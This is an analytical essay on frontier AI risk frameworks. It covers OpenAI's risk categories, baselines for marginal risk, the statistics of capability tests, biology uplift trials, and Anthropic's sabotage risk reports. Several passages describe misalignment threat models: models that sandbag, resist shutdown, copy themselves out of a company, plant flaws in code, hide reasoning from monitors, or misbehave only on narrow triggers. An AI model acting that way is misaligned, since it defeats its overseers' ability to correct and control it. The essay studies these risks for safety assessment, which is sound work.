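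OpenAI removed persuasion from its list because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. It said it would deal with them through its rules against political manipulation, investigations of misuse, and support for technical standards that show where media came from. The severity argument is reasonable for most persuasion. It is wrong for a model to win over a few thousand voters, but that would lead to thousands of deaths only through many other people's decisions. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. That may be true, but it is an argument about who should act, and a risk that no company can fix alone may still be severe.

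Persuasion returned a year later, in the legal framework that OpenAI published in May 2026. One of the framework's four areas is harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and influence operations. OpenAI calls its approach to this area exploratory. It estimates severity and probability for the other three risks but not for this one, which also has no tiers. It thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. That makes sense, because an influence campaign depends on accounts, audiences and repetition, which pre-release tests mostly cannot observe but monitors can.

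OpenAI gives two reasons for moving nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes fissile material and specialized equipment, which no chatbot can supply, so the model contributes less to the danger. But much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so OpenAI can't fully study whether its models provide it, and the size of their contribution remains unknown. Meta relies on the first, reassuring reason and considers materials a stronger bottleneck than expert information. The point about fissile material is less reassuring for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material and need no nuclear explosion. OpenAI gives them lower priority on the grounds that a nuclear attack would probably be far more severe.

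Autonomous replication is the ability of a model to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources, and to commit crimes that together cause severe harm. OpenAI moved it because the threat model was not mature enough for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories receive. This is partly because OpenAI counts only harm that a model could cause without using abilities from the Tracked Categories. A model that copied itself by hacking into servers would be using cybersecurity skills, which OpenAI already tests. It is much less clear how a model that spread by other means, perhaps by renting computers with stolen money, would cause thousands of deaths.

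### Does measurability exclude the wrong risks?

Critics can object that the measurability criterion favors risks that are easy to test over risks that are serious. Whether a test exists depends on secrecy laws, research budgets and how long people have studied the problem, none of which affects how much harm a model could do. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, since one of OpenAI's reasons for not tracking them is that the details are secret.

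The criterion still has a good justification. A Tracked Category works by comparing a model's test results with a threshold. If OpenAI tracked nuclear risk without a usable test, it could not tell which models needed safeguards, so it would have to restrict all of them or none. Restricting all of them would block some needlessly, and restricting none would mean the tracking had no effect.

OpenAI places the risks it leaves off the list in Research Categories. It promises to develop the threat models, work on better tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and considers whether the evidence supports a change in practice. Some Research Categories can also affect a deployment right away. If a model reaches High in a tracked area and has long-range autonomy, meaning it can carry out a long series of harmful actions without human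 direction, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment. For sandbagging, the company may assume the model's true ability is at the top of the plausible range. If a model can undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards must hold up despite that ability.

This answer works well for abilities that are dangerous mainly because they make other risks worse. Sandbagging harms nobody by itself, so reviewers can sensibly deal with it by adjusting how they read their cybersecurity and biology tests. The answer is weaker for nuclear weapons and autonomous replication, which could cause severe harm directly. OpenAI's "potential" responses are to make replication a Tracked Category and, for nuclear risk, to consult the government and strengthen safeguards. It sets no deadline for developing the tests that might trigger these responses. The framework has not yet been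 revised, and no Research Category has become a Tracked Category.

Tracking a risk can make a large practical difference. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including outside training and evaluation. OpenAI did not designate the model Critical until September 1. Because a threshold already existed, preliminary evidence was enough to prompt extra precautions.

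As a precaution, OpenAI also treated earlier models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. An inconclusive test can therefore lead to more safeguards for a risk already on the main list, but the same uncertainty keeps a risk that nobody can test well off that list.

Cybersecurity was a Tracked Category throughout the 15 months before the Hugging Face attack, and that did not prevent it. The attack therefore does not settle the argument in the critics' favor, even though long-range autonomy was only a Research Category during that time. Putting a risk on the list is useful only if it leads to adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a related problem with the 2025 version. It describes the new structure as more sensible than the old one, but criticizes OpenAI for generally not specifying how sure it had to be that safeguards would work.

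The measurability criterion is best used to decide how to respond to a risk, rather than whether to respond. OpenAI already handles harmful manipulation somewhat like this. The risk is on the list because of the legal rules, and the company chose monitoring because it lacked a good test.

### "Net new" depends on the baseline

The net new criterion applies marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what exists without it. Reviewers cannot calculate marginal risk until they decide what "without it" means, and their decision can make the difference between a large increase and a trivial one.

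In a hypothetical trial, people with basic technical training attempt a harmless task that resembles making a known toxin. Each group uses different tools, and 40% of the people using the new model with its safeguards removed finish the task.

| What the comparison group could use | Share who finished | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 5% | 35 percentage points |
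| Today's tools, but no AI model | 10% | 30 points |
| The best rival model, with its safeguards working | 12% | 28 points |
| The best rival model, without safeguards | 36% | 4 points |

The model makes novices eight times as likely to succeed as they would be with 2021 tools, a gain of 35 percentage points. That would be strong evidence that it had reached OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, which compares novices using the model with novices who have unlimited access to 2021 tools. The gain over a rival model without safeguards is only 4 points. Both figures are correct. The larger one measures how much novices' chances have improved since 2021, and the smaller one measures roughly how much a company would reduce those chances by withholding this model if every would-be attacker could use the rival.

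The two rows for the rival model also show why reviewers should compare their model with what people can actually obtain, not just with what a competitor's model is able to do. If the rival model reliably refuses dangerous requests, attackers can't get much from it, and releasing an unguarded model would add 28 points.

Reviewers who use a fixed 2021 baseline will attribute improvements in non-AI tools to the model. In the example, 5 of the 35 points come from such improvements, which include clearer published methods and cheaper equipment. Comparing the model with today's non-AI tools avoids this problem, but such comparisons will become harder to run as companies build AI into search engines and laboratory software.

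Companies compare new models with different baselines. OpenAI compares biological and chemical assistance with 2021 tools, but measures self-improvement against its researchers' productivity in 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft considered what a model added to currently available tools, including models that anyone can download. The Forum also reported in 2025 that Meta counted other frontier models among existing tools. Meta's 2026 text instead uses as its baseline what people could do without general-purpose AI. A model that only matched its rivals might therefore count as adding something new under the 2026 text, although it would not have under the earlier description.

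A baseline that moves with the market creates a problem the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose that 10% of novices can finish the task without AI, and that six companies in turn release models that each raise the success rate by five points. If reviewers object only to increases of ten points or more, all six models pass, even though the success rate has risen to 40%. A reckless company can also move the baseline for everyone by releasing one dangerous model.

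The Forum sees problems with fixed baselines too. A company that holds to an old standard while its competitors ignore it may fall behind without making anyone safer. In the example, withholding the new model could be needless, since attackers would still have a rival model that works almost as well, and it would deny legitimate researchers a better tool.

Reviewers can avoid much of this conflict by using each baseline for a different decision. A fixed baseline, or one without AI, is better for deciding whether a danger belongs on the list and whether a model has reached a threshold, because the danger still counts when competitors' models pose it too. The current market is better for judging what a particular restriction would achieve. The Frontier Model Forum describes an earlier Anthropic policy that worked roughly this way. Anthropic compared a model's risk without safeguards to a fixed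 2023 baseline, but it could reconsider which safeguards it required if another developer passed the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

### When a rival releases without safeguards

OpenAI has a similar provision. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in a tracked area and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. The model's tier does not change. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened, and it may make the adjustment only if it:

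- finds that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose anyone can download the unguarded rival model in the example for free. OpenAI might argue that strict identity checks on its own model no longer prevent many attacks, since an attacker can use the rival model instead. It could then drop the checks but keep its filters for dangerous requests, and announce the change. If only 50 vetted laboratories had access to the rival model, the argument would fail, because most attackers could not get the model.

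The requirement about overall risk is the most important protection. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival means little if the rival has no safeguards, since even a weak filter would satisfy it. But OpenAI judges overall risk itself, and it could easily overlook a gradual rise in risk if it considered only the next small increase. A 4-point rise may look harmless on its own even when it is the latest of several, so OpenAI should also report the total change from a fixed baseline whenever it uses the provision.

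If several companies adopted the provision, it could also set off a chain of reductions in safeguards. If one company released a model with no safeguards, a second could weaken its own but keep them slightly stronger than the first company's. A third could then make the same argument about the second. Every company after the first would still have stronger safeguards than the one it was responding to, yet protection would fall across the industry. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to compare them. That would expose a company that fell behind the rest, but it would not stop the baseline from falling.

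## What tests and trials prove about a capability

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. The result should raise or lower a reviewer's estimate of a risk, but it rarely settles the question. The estimate should change more when a dangerous model is much more likely than a harmless one to produce that result, or much less likely. If nearly every modern model passes a test, a pass is little evidence of danger, even if the questions sound alarming.

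### Scores, experts and comparison groups

Automated tests are the cheapest kind. Testers give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and a program marks the answers, so a company can repeat the test on every new version. OpenAI wants its preset indicative scores to have high precision, meaning that most alarms are correct, and high recall, meaning that few dangerous models go undetected. Lowering a score improves recall but worsens precision.

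In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. They can follow up a promising answer, notice that a plausible-sounding plan would fail, and try approaches that no question-writer thought of. The results depend heavily on who the experts are. Red-teamers also usually work without a comparison group, so they can find out what a model reveals but not whether that gives an attacker an advantage. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described this problem in biology, where testers had already extracted dangerous information from models, but it was unclear whether the models made that information any easier to get than the internet did.

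A controlled uplift trial can measure uplift, which is how much a model improves people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly assign some people to work with the model and others to work without it, then compare how well the two groups do. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled to begin with. Trials are slow, though, and their results depend on the participants' skill with the model as well as the model's ability.

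### Why a poor score is only a lower bound

A model may score badly because it lacks an ability or because testers failed to elicit it, meaning bring it out. OpenAI tries to approximate the most that a capable attacker could get from the model. Its testers use the highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffold (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps). If OpenAI planned to let people download the model, testers might also retrain it, because attackers could do the same.

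OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability. If a model completes a task, testers know it can do so under those conditions, but if it fails, they know only that they could not get it to succeed with the tools they had. Someone may build a better scaffold six months after release that lets the same model do more than it did in the review.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that these tests are meant to find an upper bound on what a model can do. A review does need one. Reviewers can restrict a model because it did something dangerous, but to approve it without safeguards they have to believe there is something it cannot do. They can get closer to an upper bound by leaving a margin, for example by setting the indicative score well below the level that would worry them. They can also check how much the score rises with more effort.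 If a better scaffold and another week of work add almost nothing, the model is probably near its limit, at least with known methods.

### What a clean result leaves behind

Suppose reviewers think there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, perhaps because its predecessor came close. Their test detects the ability in 70% of models that have it and gives a false positive for 10% of models that lack it. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the ability.

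| Test result | Models with the ability | Models without it | Chance that a model with this result has the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 140 | 80 | about 64% |
| Clean | 60 | 720 | about 7.7% |

A clean result lowers the chance that the model has the dangerous ability from 20% to 7.7%. That reduction is useful, but 7.7% may still be too high if the ability could contribute to thousands of deaths. More than a third of the flagged models are harmless, which is a good reason to investigate further before restricting anything.

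If the test detects the ability only 40% of the time, 120 of the dangerous models test clean instead of 60, and a model that tests clean still has about a 14% chance of being dangerous. Weak elicitation can easily lower the detection rate this much, even when the questions are good.

A second test helps if it can catch what the first one missed. If two independent tests with 70% detection both came back clean, the chance that the model has the capability would be about 2.7%. With two versions of the same quiz, which any given model will pass or fail together, the chance would stay at about 7.7%. A long list of clean results may therefore be weaker evidence than it appears.

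All these figures depend on assumptions that reviewers should write down. The 20% is a judgment, and reasonable people may start from different numbers. The detection rate is hard to establish because nobody has a large collection of models known to be dangerous to try the test on. Above all, the test conditions have to match actual use. If attackers will have better tools or more patience than the testers did, the test detects less of the ability that matters, and the true figure may be closer to 14% than to 7.7%.

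### No failures in 3,000 runs

For some risks, reviewers need to know how often a model fails. Suppose a model's predecessor deleted customers' files. Engineers believe they have fixed the fault, and testers run the new model 3,000 times without losing a file. When a test produces no failures, dividing three by the number of runs gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which here is about 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 good runs in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. At any higher rate, a clean record would be less likely.

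If a test shows only that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, a million uses could produce anywhere from zero to about 1,000 failures. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. Testers might manage that for a task that takes seconds, but not for one that takes a day.

The rule also assumes that testers noticed every failure, that the model stays the same after the test, and that the runs were independent. If the 3,000 runs were 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, they are closer to 30 observations, and the fault could affect nearly 10% of the kinds of task that customers bring.

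The assumption most likely to fail is again that the test matches real use. Suppose the model deletes files only when a disk is nearly full, and every test ran on an empty disk. The 3,000 clean runs then provide no evidence about that fault. The mismatch is worse with misuse because attackers deliberately search for the rare request that works and then repeat it. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests therefore puts no limit on how often attackers can make the model fail.

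### The first biology studies

Researchers have used all of these methods to find out whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Two studies from January 2024 tested models that are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4. Everyone answered five written questions, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. Experts who did not know who had used GPT-4 marked the answers for accuracy out of 10. Biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically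 significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 people it could have detected only very large effects. Participants had at most five hours, the model had no tools, and nobody did laboratory work. Only the biologists received a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the difference between 0.88 and 0.25 may partly reflect which version each group used.

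In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 36 participants plan an attack in small groups, some with the internet alone and some with one of two AI models as well. According to the certification company AI CERTs, judges scored the plans on a nine-point scale, and those made with AI averaged 0.22 points lower. Chance could easily explain the difference. The best plan came from a group that concentrated on jailbreaking, or getting around a model's refusals. One group is weak evidence, but its result suggests that refusals held back some of the others. If so, the study came closer to measuring residual risk than the models' full ability.

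RAND, the research institute that published the study, wrote in its summary that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND and OpenAI may both have overstated their conclusions. RAND had studied only the ability to write a plan, which is one part of an attack.

These studies should have led reviewers in early 2024 to lower their risk estimates for models like GPT-4 somewhat, and they gave no grounds for restricting such models further. They could not rule out that the models gave some help, and they provided almost no evidence about the next generation, so biology still belonged on the list of routine tests.

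### Planning and knowledge

Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that in 2024 Anthropic ran an experiment with basic biology procedures and found no evidence that Claude improved people's performance. In a later trial, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. One group had only the internet, and the other could also use Claude without its normal safeguards. People who used the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, scored higher and made fewer of the errors that the expert graders considered important, and Claude Opus 4 helped the most.

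The trial did not test whether anyone could get the materials, do the practical work or persist for long enough. Samples in this field were also very small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier uplift studies for using as few as 8 to 10 people. Reviewers should have responded to the trial's result by raising their estimate of the risk at the planning stage and looking for better evidence about the rest. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards as a precaution.

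Zhang and colleagues ran a larger computer-based study, with 57 participants who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from 2025. They worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a ratio of about 3.4. The researchers describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

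On one set of practical virology questions, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1%, and experts using the internet 22.2%. AI made a clear difference on seven of the eight sets. On the other set, the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which suggests that much of the benefit came from finding the right information.

The models often did better alone than the novices using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, for example, the best model scored 49% and assisted novices scored 25%. The novices left much of the models' ability unused, so a trial with unskilled users can greatly underestimate what a skilled user would achieve with the same models.

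The study has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and a few found test questions posted online. Zhang and colleagues base their conclusion that the models' safeguards hardly hindered anyone on the 89.6% of AI users who gave no sign of difficulty with them, which is weaker evidence than a count of how often the models refused. Still, after this study a reviewer could no longer assume that a lack of expert knowledge would stop most novices, which left the laboratory work as the remaining barrier.

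### The laboratory trial of 2025

Before 2025, the few studies that put novices in a laboratory had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by the research group Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. Both groups attempted five tasks without instruction, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

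Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through each procedure. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

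This result offers limited reassurance. The researchers had planned for about 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it, but so few finished in either group that the trial had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

These figures work like the detection rates in the earlier calculation. Suppose a reviewer thought before the trial that AI was equally likely to have tripled the odds or to have had no effect. With a 5% false alarm rate, a result that was not significant would leave a 22% chance that AI had tripled the odds. If the reviewer were instead comparing a doubling with no effect, the same result would leave about a 40% chance of a doubling. The trial was therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect but poor evidence against a modest one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular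 biology?* draws much the same conclusion.

The result surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. According to METR (2026), several of them then lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together once people had seen the result and each other's answers. The forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs, so uplift at one step does not raise the whole risk by the same factor.

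The trial should have lowered the estimated risk from hands-on help by mid-2025 models and left the estimate for planning and knowledge unchanged. It supplied good equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. But the trial may have understated what the models could do. Four in ten AI users never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

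### Why the result aged quickly

Many people attribute the trial's result to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from laboratory work and is hard to learn from text. If that were the whole explanation, better models would not help much. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on one task whose first step, planning on a computer, needed no manual skill.

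The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the whole task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. A lack of practical skill may therefore have been a smaller obstacle than it first appeared, though the 29 may also have been the more capable participants. The models that participants used often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

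*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review of the field, cites work in which current models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. OpenAI's High threshold concerns people with "a basic relevant technical background", so a weak result for complete beginners would not show that a model was below that threshold.

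Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience is therefore a poor safeguard. The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than nine in ten novices failed, even with a stocked laboratory and eight weeks to practice, so inexperience stopped most people. But five succeeded without any AI, and a safeguard that fails for one person in fifteen is not much use if many people try.

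The Stanford biologist Drew Endy considers the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, according to the Greek news site Enikos (2026), which summarized a *New York Times* analysis from September. Endy thinks this could change as developers improve models built specifically for biology.

A reviewer in December 2026 should not use the 2025 trial as reassurance about a current model. The known mistakes that held its participants back are largely gone, and the remaining obstacles may be smaller than they looked. The estimate for hands-on help should go back up, but how far will be uncertain until someone repeats the trial with newer models.

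*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes the newest trial, a small study of whether a pre-launch version of the Beam model gave novices more help with planning than Kimi K3, another AI model. The study involved one pathogen and no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. Because its baseline was another AI model, it is evidence about what withholding Beam would achieve, not about whether Beam has reached a capability threshold. The trial is so small that it should barely change a reviewer's view even of what withholding Beam would achieve.

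### Tests that models have outgrown

As models improve, they saturate tests, scoring so well that the results no longer help reviewers separate dangerous models from harmless ones. METR explains that companies could once rule out some biological risks because models did worse than experts on written tests. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That April, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 did not reach the High threshold in biology. Both findings can be right, since a written test is only a loose proxy for practical help, but with a score that high, the decision had to rest on other evidence.

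A test can stop being reassuring long before models get full marks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists the Virology Capabilities Test, the source of those troubleshooting questions, as unsaturated because leading models score only about 52%. Their scores can still rise, so the test remains useful for ranking them. But experts score about 22%, so the developer of a leading model can no longer cite its score as evidence that the model falls short of a specialist.

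Saturation also makes alarms less informative. A test might now flag 95% of models with a dangerous ability and 90% of models without it. An alarm would then raise the estimated chance that a model has the ability from 20% to only about 21%. A company that kept the old indicative score and restricted every model that reached it would restrict many models needlessly.

Developers are replacing the old tests with harder ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that OpenAI recently reported. In Bio-Probe, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished academic results, so the model cannot have memorized the answers. EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent accurate new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. Sequitur Research measured how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra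 could carry out by itself in simulation, using harmless organisms. These tests are exploratory, and Bio-Probe's 21 results are a very small sample. A high score would be evidence of scientific skill, but reviewers would still have to work out how much that skill would help someone make a weapon.

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic said that its methods for assessing whether models can automate research were saturating, as biology tests were. It also reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a high level of knowledge about known biological and chemical weapons, but rated the overall risk from them "very low but not negligible" after accounting for its safeguards. When knowledge tests can no longer rule out danger, the case for release has to rely more on safeguards.

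Physical trials are the most informative replacement for written tests, but they take too long to run before each release. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, comparable to some leading biology tests, and considers skilled staff a greater constraint than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds that a model might recognize a trial and underperform.

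METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, testing several models in each, and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run before every release. Companies would develop safeguards in the meantime, so that they had them ready if a trial produced worrying results. This is sensible for models that a company keeps on its own servers, because it can tighten the safeguards after release. If people have already downloaded a model, a worrying result six months later comes too late, because the company cannot take the model back.

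## Arguing about misalignment that has not been observed

Reviewers can test whether a model can break into a network by giving it a practice network to attack. Testing whether it would sabotage its own developer is much harder, because a misaligned model might behave well in every test and do harm only when an unusual opportunity came up. No reviewer can responsibly create that opportunity, so reviewers have to draw conclusions about behavior nobody has seen from things they can observe, such as how earlier models behaved and how well this one keeps a secret.

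### Safety cases

Companies have begun to set out this reasoning in safety cases, the structured arguments that Google DeepMind already requires for some releases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. A safety case divides an overall claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For example, the claim that staff can safely use a model might depend on the claims that it has no tendency toward sabotage and that monitors would catch an attempt. Someone who disagrees can then point to the claim they doubt, which is hard to do with a bare verdict of "low risk". The format doesn't guarantee good reasoning, though. A case may look complete even if it leaves out a danger that its writers never thought of.

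OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines extend the method to training runs that are still in progress. An argument this early is useful because a model can cause harm before anyone proposes to deploy it, as the containment failure that month showed. But evidence is also scarcest at this stage, because staff have not used the model yet and training keeps changing it, so a test result from one week may not hold the next. A safety case for a training run therefore needs to specify what would reopen it, such as a jump in capability or an alert from a monitor. It is too early to tell how strict OpenAI will be about this.

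### Anthropic's earlier sabotage reports

Anthropic has published a series of such arguments about its own models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, writes that the report took six months and needed information from hundreds of people. Anthropic (2025) completed the main draft on August 20 and published the report on October 28, by which time its evidence was several months old. Developers usually argue that a model is incapable of serious harm, that it is aligned, or that their controls would stop it. Bowman found this approach inadequate for current models, which could already do some "quite scary things" without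 monitoring.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, which METR also reviewed, reached nearly the same verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic made four claims:

- its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals of its own;
- an alignment audit had found no such goals;
- the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from the audit;
- it could not plan well enough, or reason enough out of sight, to get ambitious sabotage past the safeguards.

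Anthropic considered none of these sufficient on its own. For the claim about training, it cited deliberate attempts to make misaligned models. In one project, researchers had to use heavy-handed methods to give a model a hidden objective, and then needed more training to stop it from readily revealing it. Anthropic also had a Claude model score every training environment from 0 to 100 for whether it might reward power-seeking, and no environment scored above 18.

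Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was probably safe because a similar model, Opus 4.5, had been widely used without warning signs. It said this inference would fail if the new model were far more capable or had been trained differently. Two months later, Anthropic had to assess Claude Mythos Preview, which was a much larger step up. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for that model has separate sections on whether the model could reason opaquely, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively, abilities that would help a model carry out a hidden plan.

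### How the August 2026 assessment divides the risk

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has a more formal argument in its section "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". The argument covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2, as they stood on July 15. Model 2 is slightly more capable overall. Anthropic does not intend to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

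The threat is a model that uses its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make later serious harm more likely. Anthropic describes eight pathways. A model could hold back effort on safety research or sabotage particular projects. It could plant flaws in code or training data to help a future misaligned model. It could copy itself outside the company, or keep running inside it without authorization. It could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

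Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. This definition excludes honest mistakes, which the February threat model included in high-stakes situations, so the two assessments measure slightly different things.

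The report then sorts misalignment into three kinds. *Known* misalignment is any form that Anthropic has reason to think exists. *Unknown pervasive* misalignment would appear across a broad range of situations, so training or testing should give it a chance to show. *Unknown context-dependent* misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, Anthropic breaks the risk into the same three factors:

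risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

Adding the results gives the risk from misalignment that arises naturally and acts through the eight pathways. The table shows Anthropic's ratings. The numbers in the last column are invented and use a scale where 100 is the worst harm considered.

| Kind | Probability | Expected harm if present | Share unmitigated | Invented example |
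|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High; Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low | 100% × 0.1 × 10% = 0.01 |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low | 1% × 50 × 50% = 0.25 |
| Unknown context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low | 10% × 5 × 10% = 0.05 |

The invented total is 0.31, and about four-fifths of it comes from pervasive misalignment, although that is the least likely kind. If the probability of pervasive misalignment were 2% instead of 1%, the total would rise to 0.56. Removing all known misalignment would barely change the total. If the real numbers are at all similar, the verdict depends mostly on how confident Anthropic can be that its models have no serious, widespread misalignment that it has failed to notice.

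### The main claims

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to study and restrain them. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at keeping incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving only at well-chosen moments. Nearly everything else in the argument depends on this claim because it lets Anthropic treat a clean record as reassuring. If a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance of hidden misalignment and an audit then finds nothing, that chance falls to about 1% if the audit would expose 90% of misaligned models, but only to about 9% if the models are so good at hiding that it would expose 10%.

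Claim 2 is that known misalignment has low expected harm. Anthropic acknowledges that its models sometimes behave badly, but thinks they do so in trying to complete their assigned task. It made this judgment before it had reviewed transcripts of an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

Anthropic combines four lines of evidence for Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on each of the first two, its experience with earlier models and its alignment audit, and only "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the others, the evidence from deliberately misaligned models and from the training process. Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only if they would not all be wrong together. The experience with earlier models and the audit both assume that Anthropic would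 have noticed a problem, so together they provide less support than they appear to.

Anthropic is less confident in Claim 4, which concerns misalignment confined to some contexts. Testers cannot try every context, and an odd detail can trigger bad behavior. Qureshi describes research by Owain Evans in which mentioning the sea was enough to make a model behave badly, even in unrelated conversations. A model like that can pass standard safety tests if no tester mentions the sea. Anthropic relies partly on the difficulty of causing a catastrophe. A model would have to get many steps right, and Anthropic doubts that current models can.

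Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. For reversible harm, the argument is that a misaligned model would probably try to cause harm more than once, many attempts would happen where monitors operate, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then fix the problem. If monitors have a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, they have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. But if all 20 attempts exploit the same gap, the chance could stay near 10%. The argument also requires that the early attempts do no lasting damage, so Anthropic argues separately about harms that staff could not undo.

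For the worst case, in which a model has unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic makes the weaker claim that mitigation would be "somewhat likely" (Claim 6). It also claims that the eight pathways cover the danger well enough (Claim 7). Finally, it claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, because anyone responsible would have to evade monitoring and would need a motive for causing a catastrophe (Claim 8).

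### Why the rating rose

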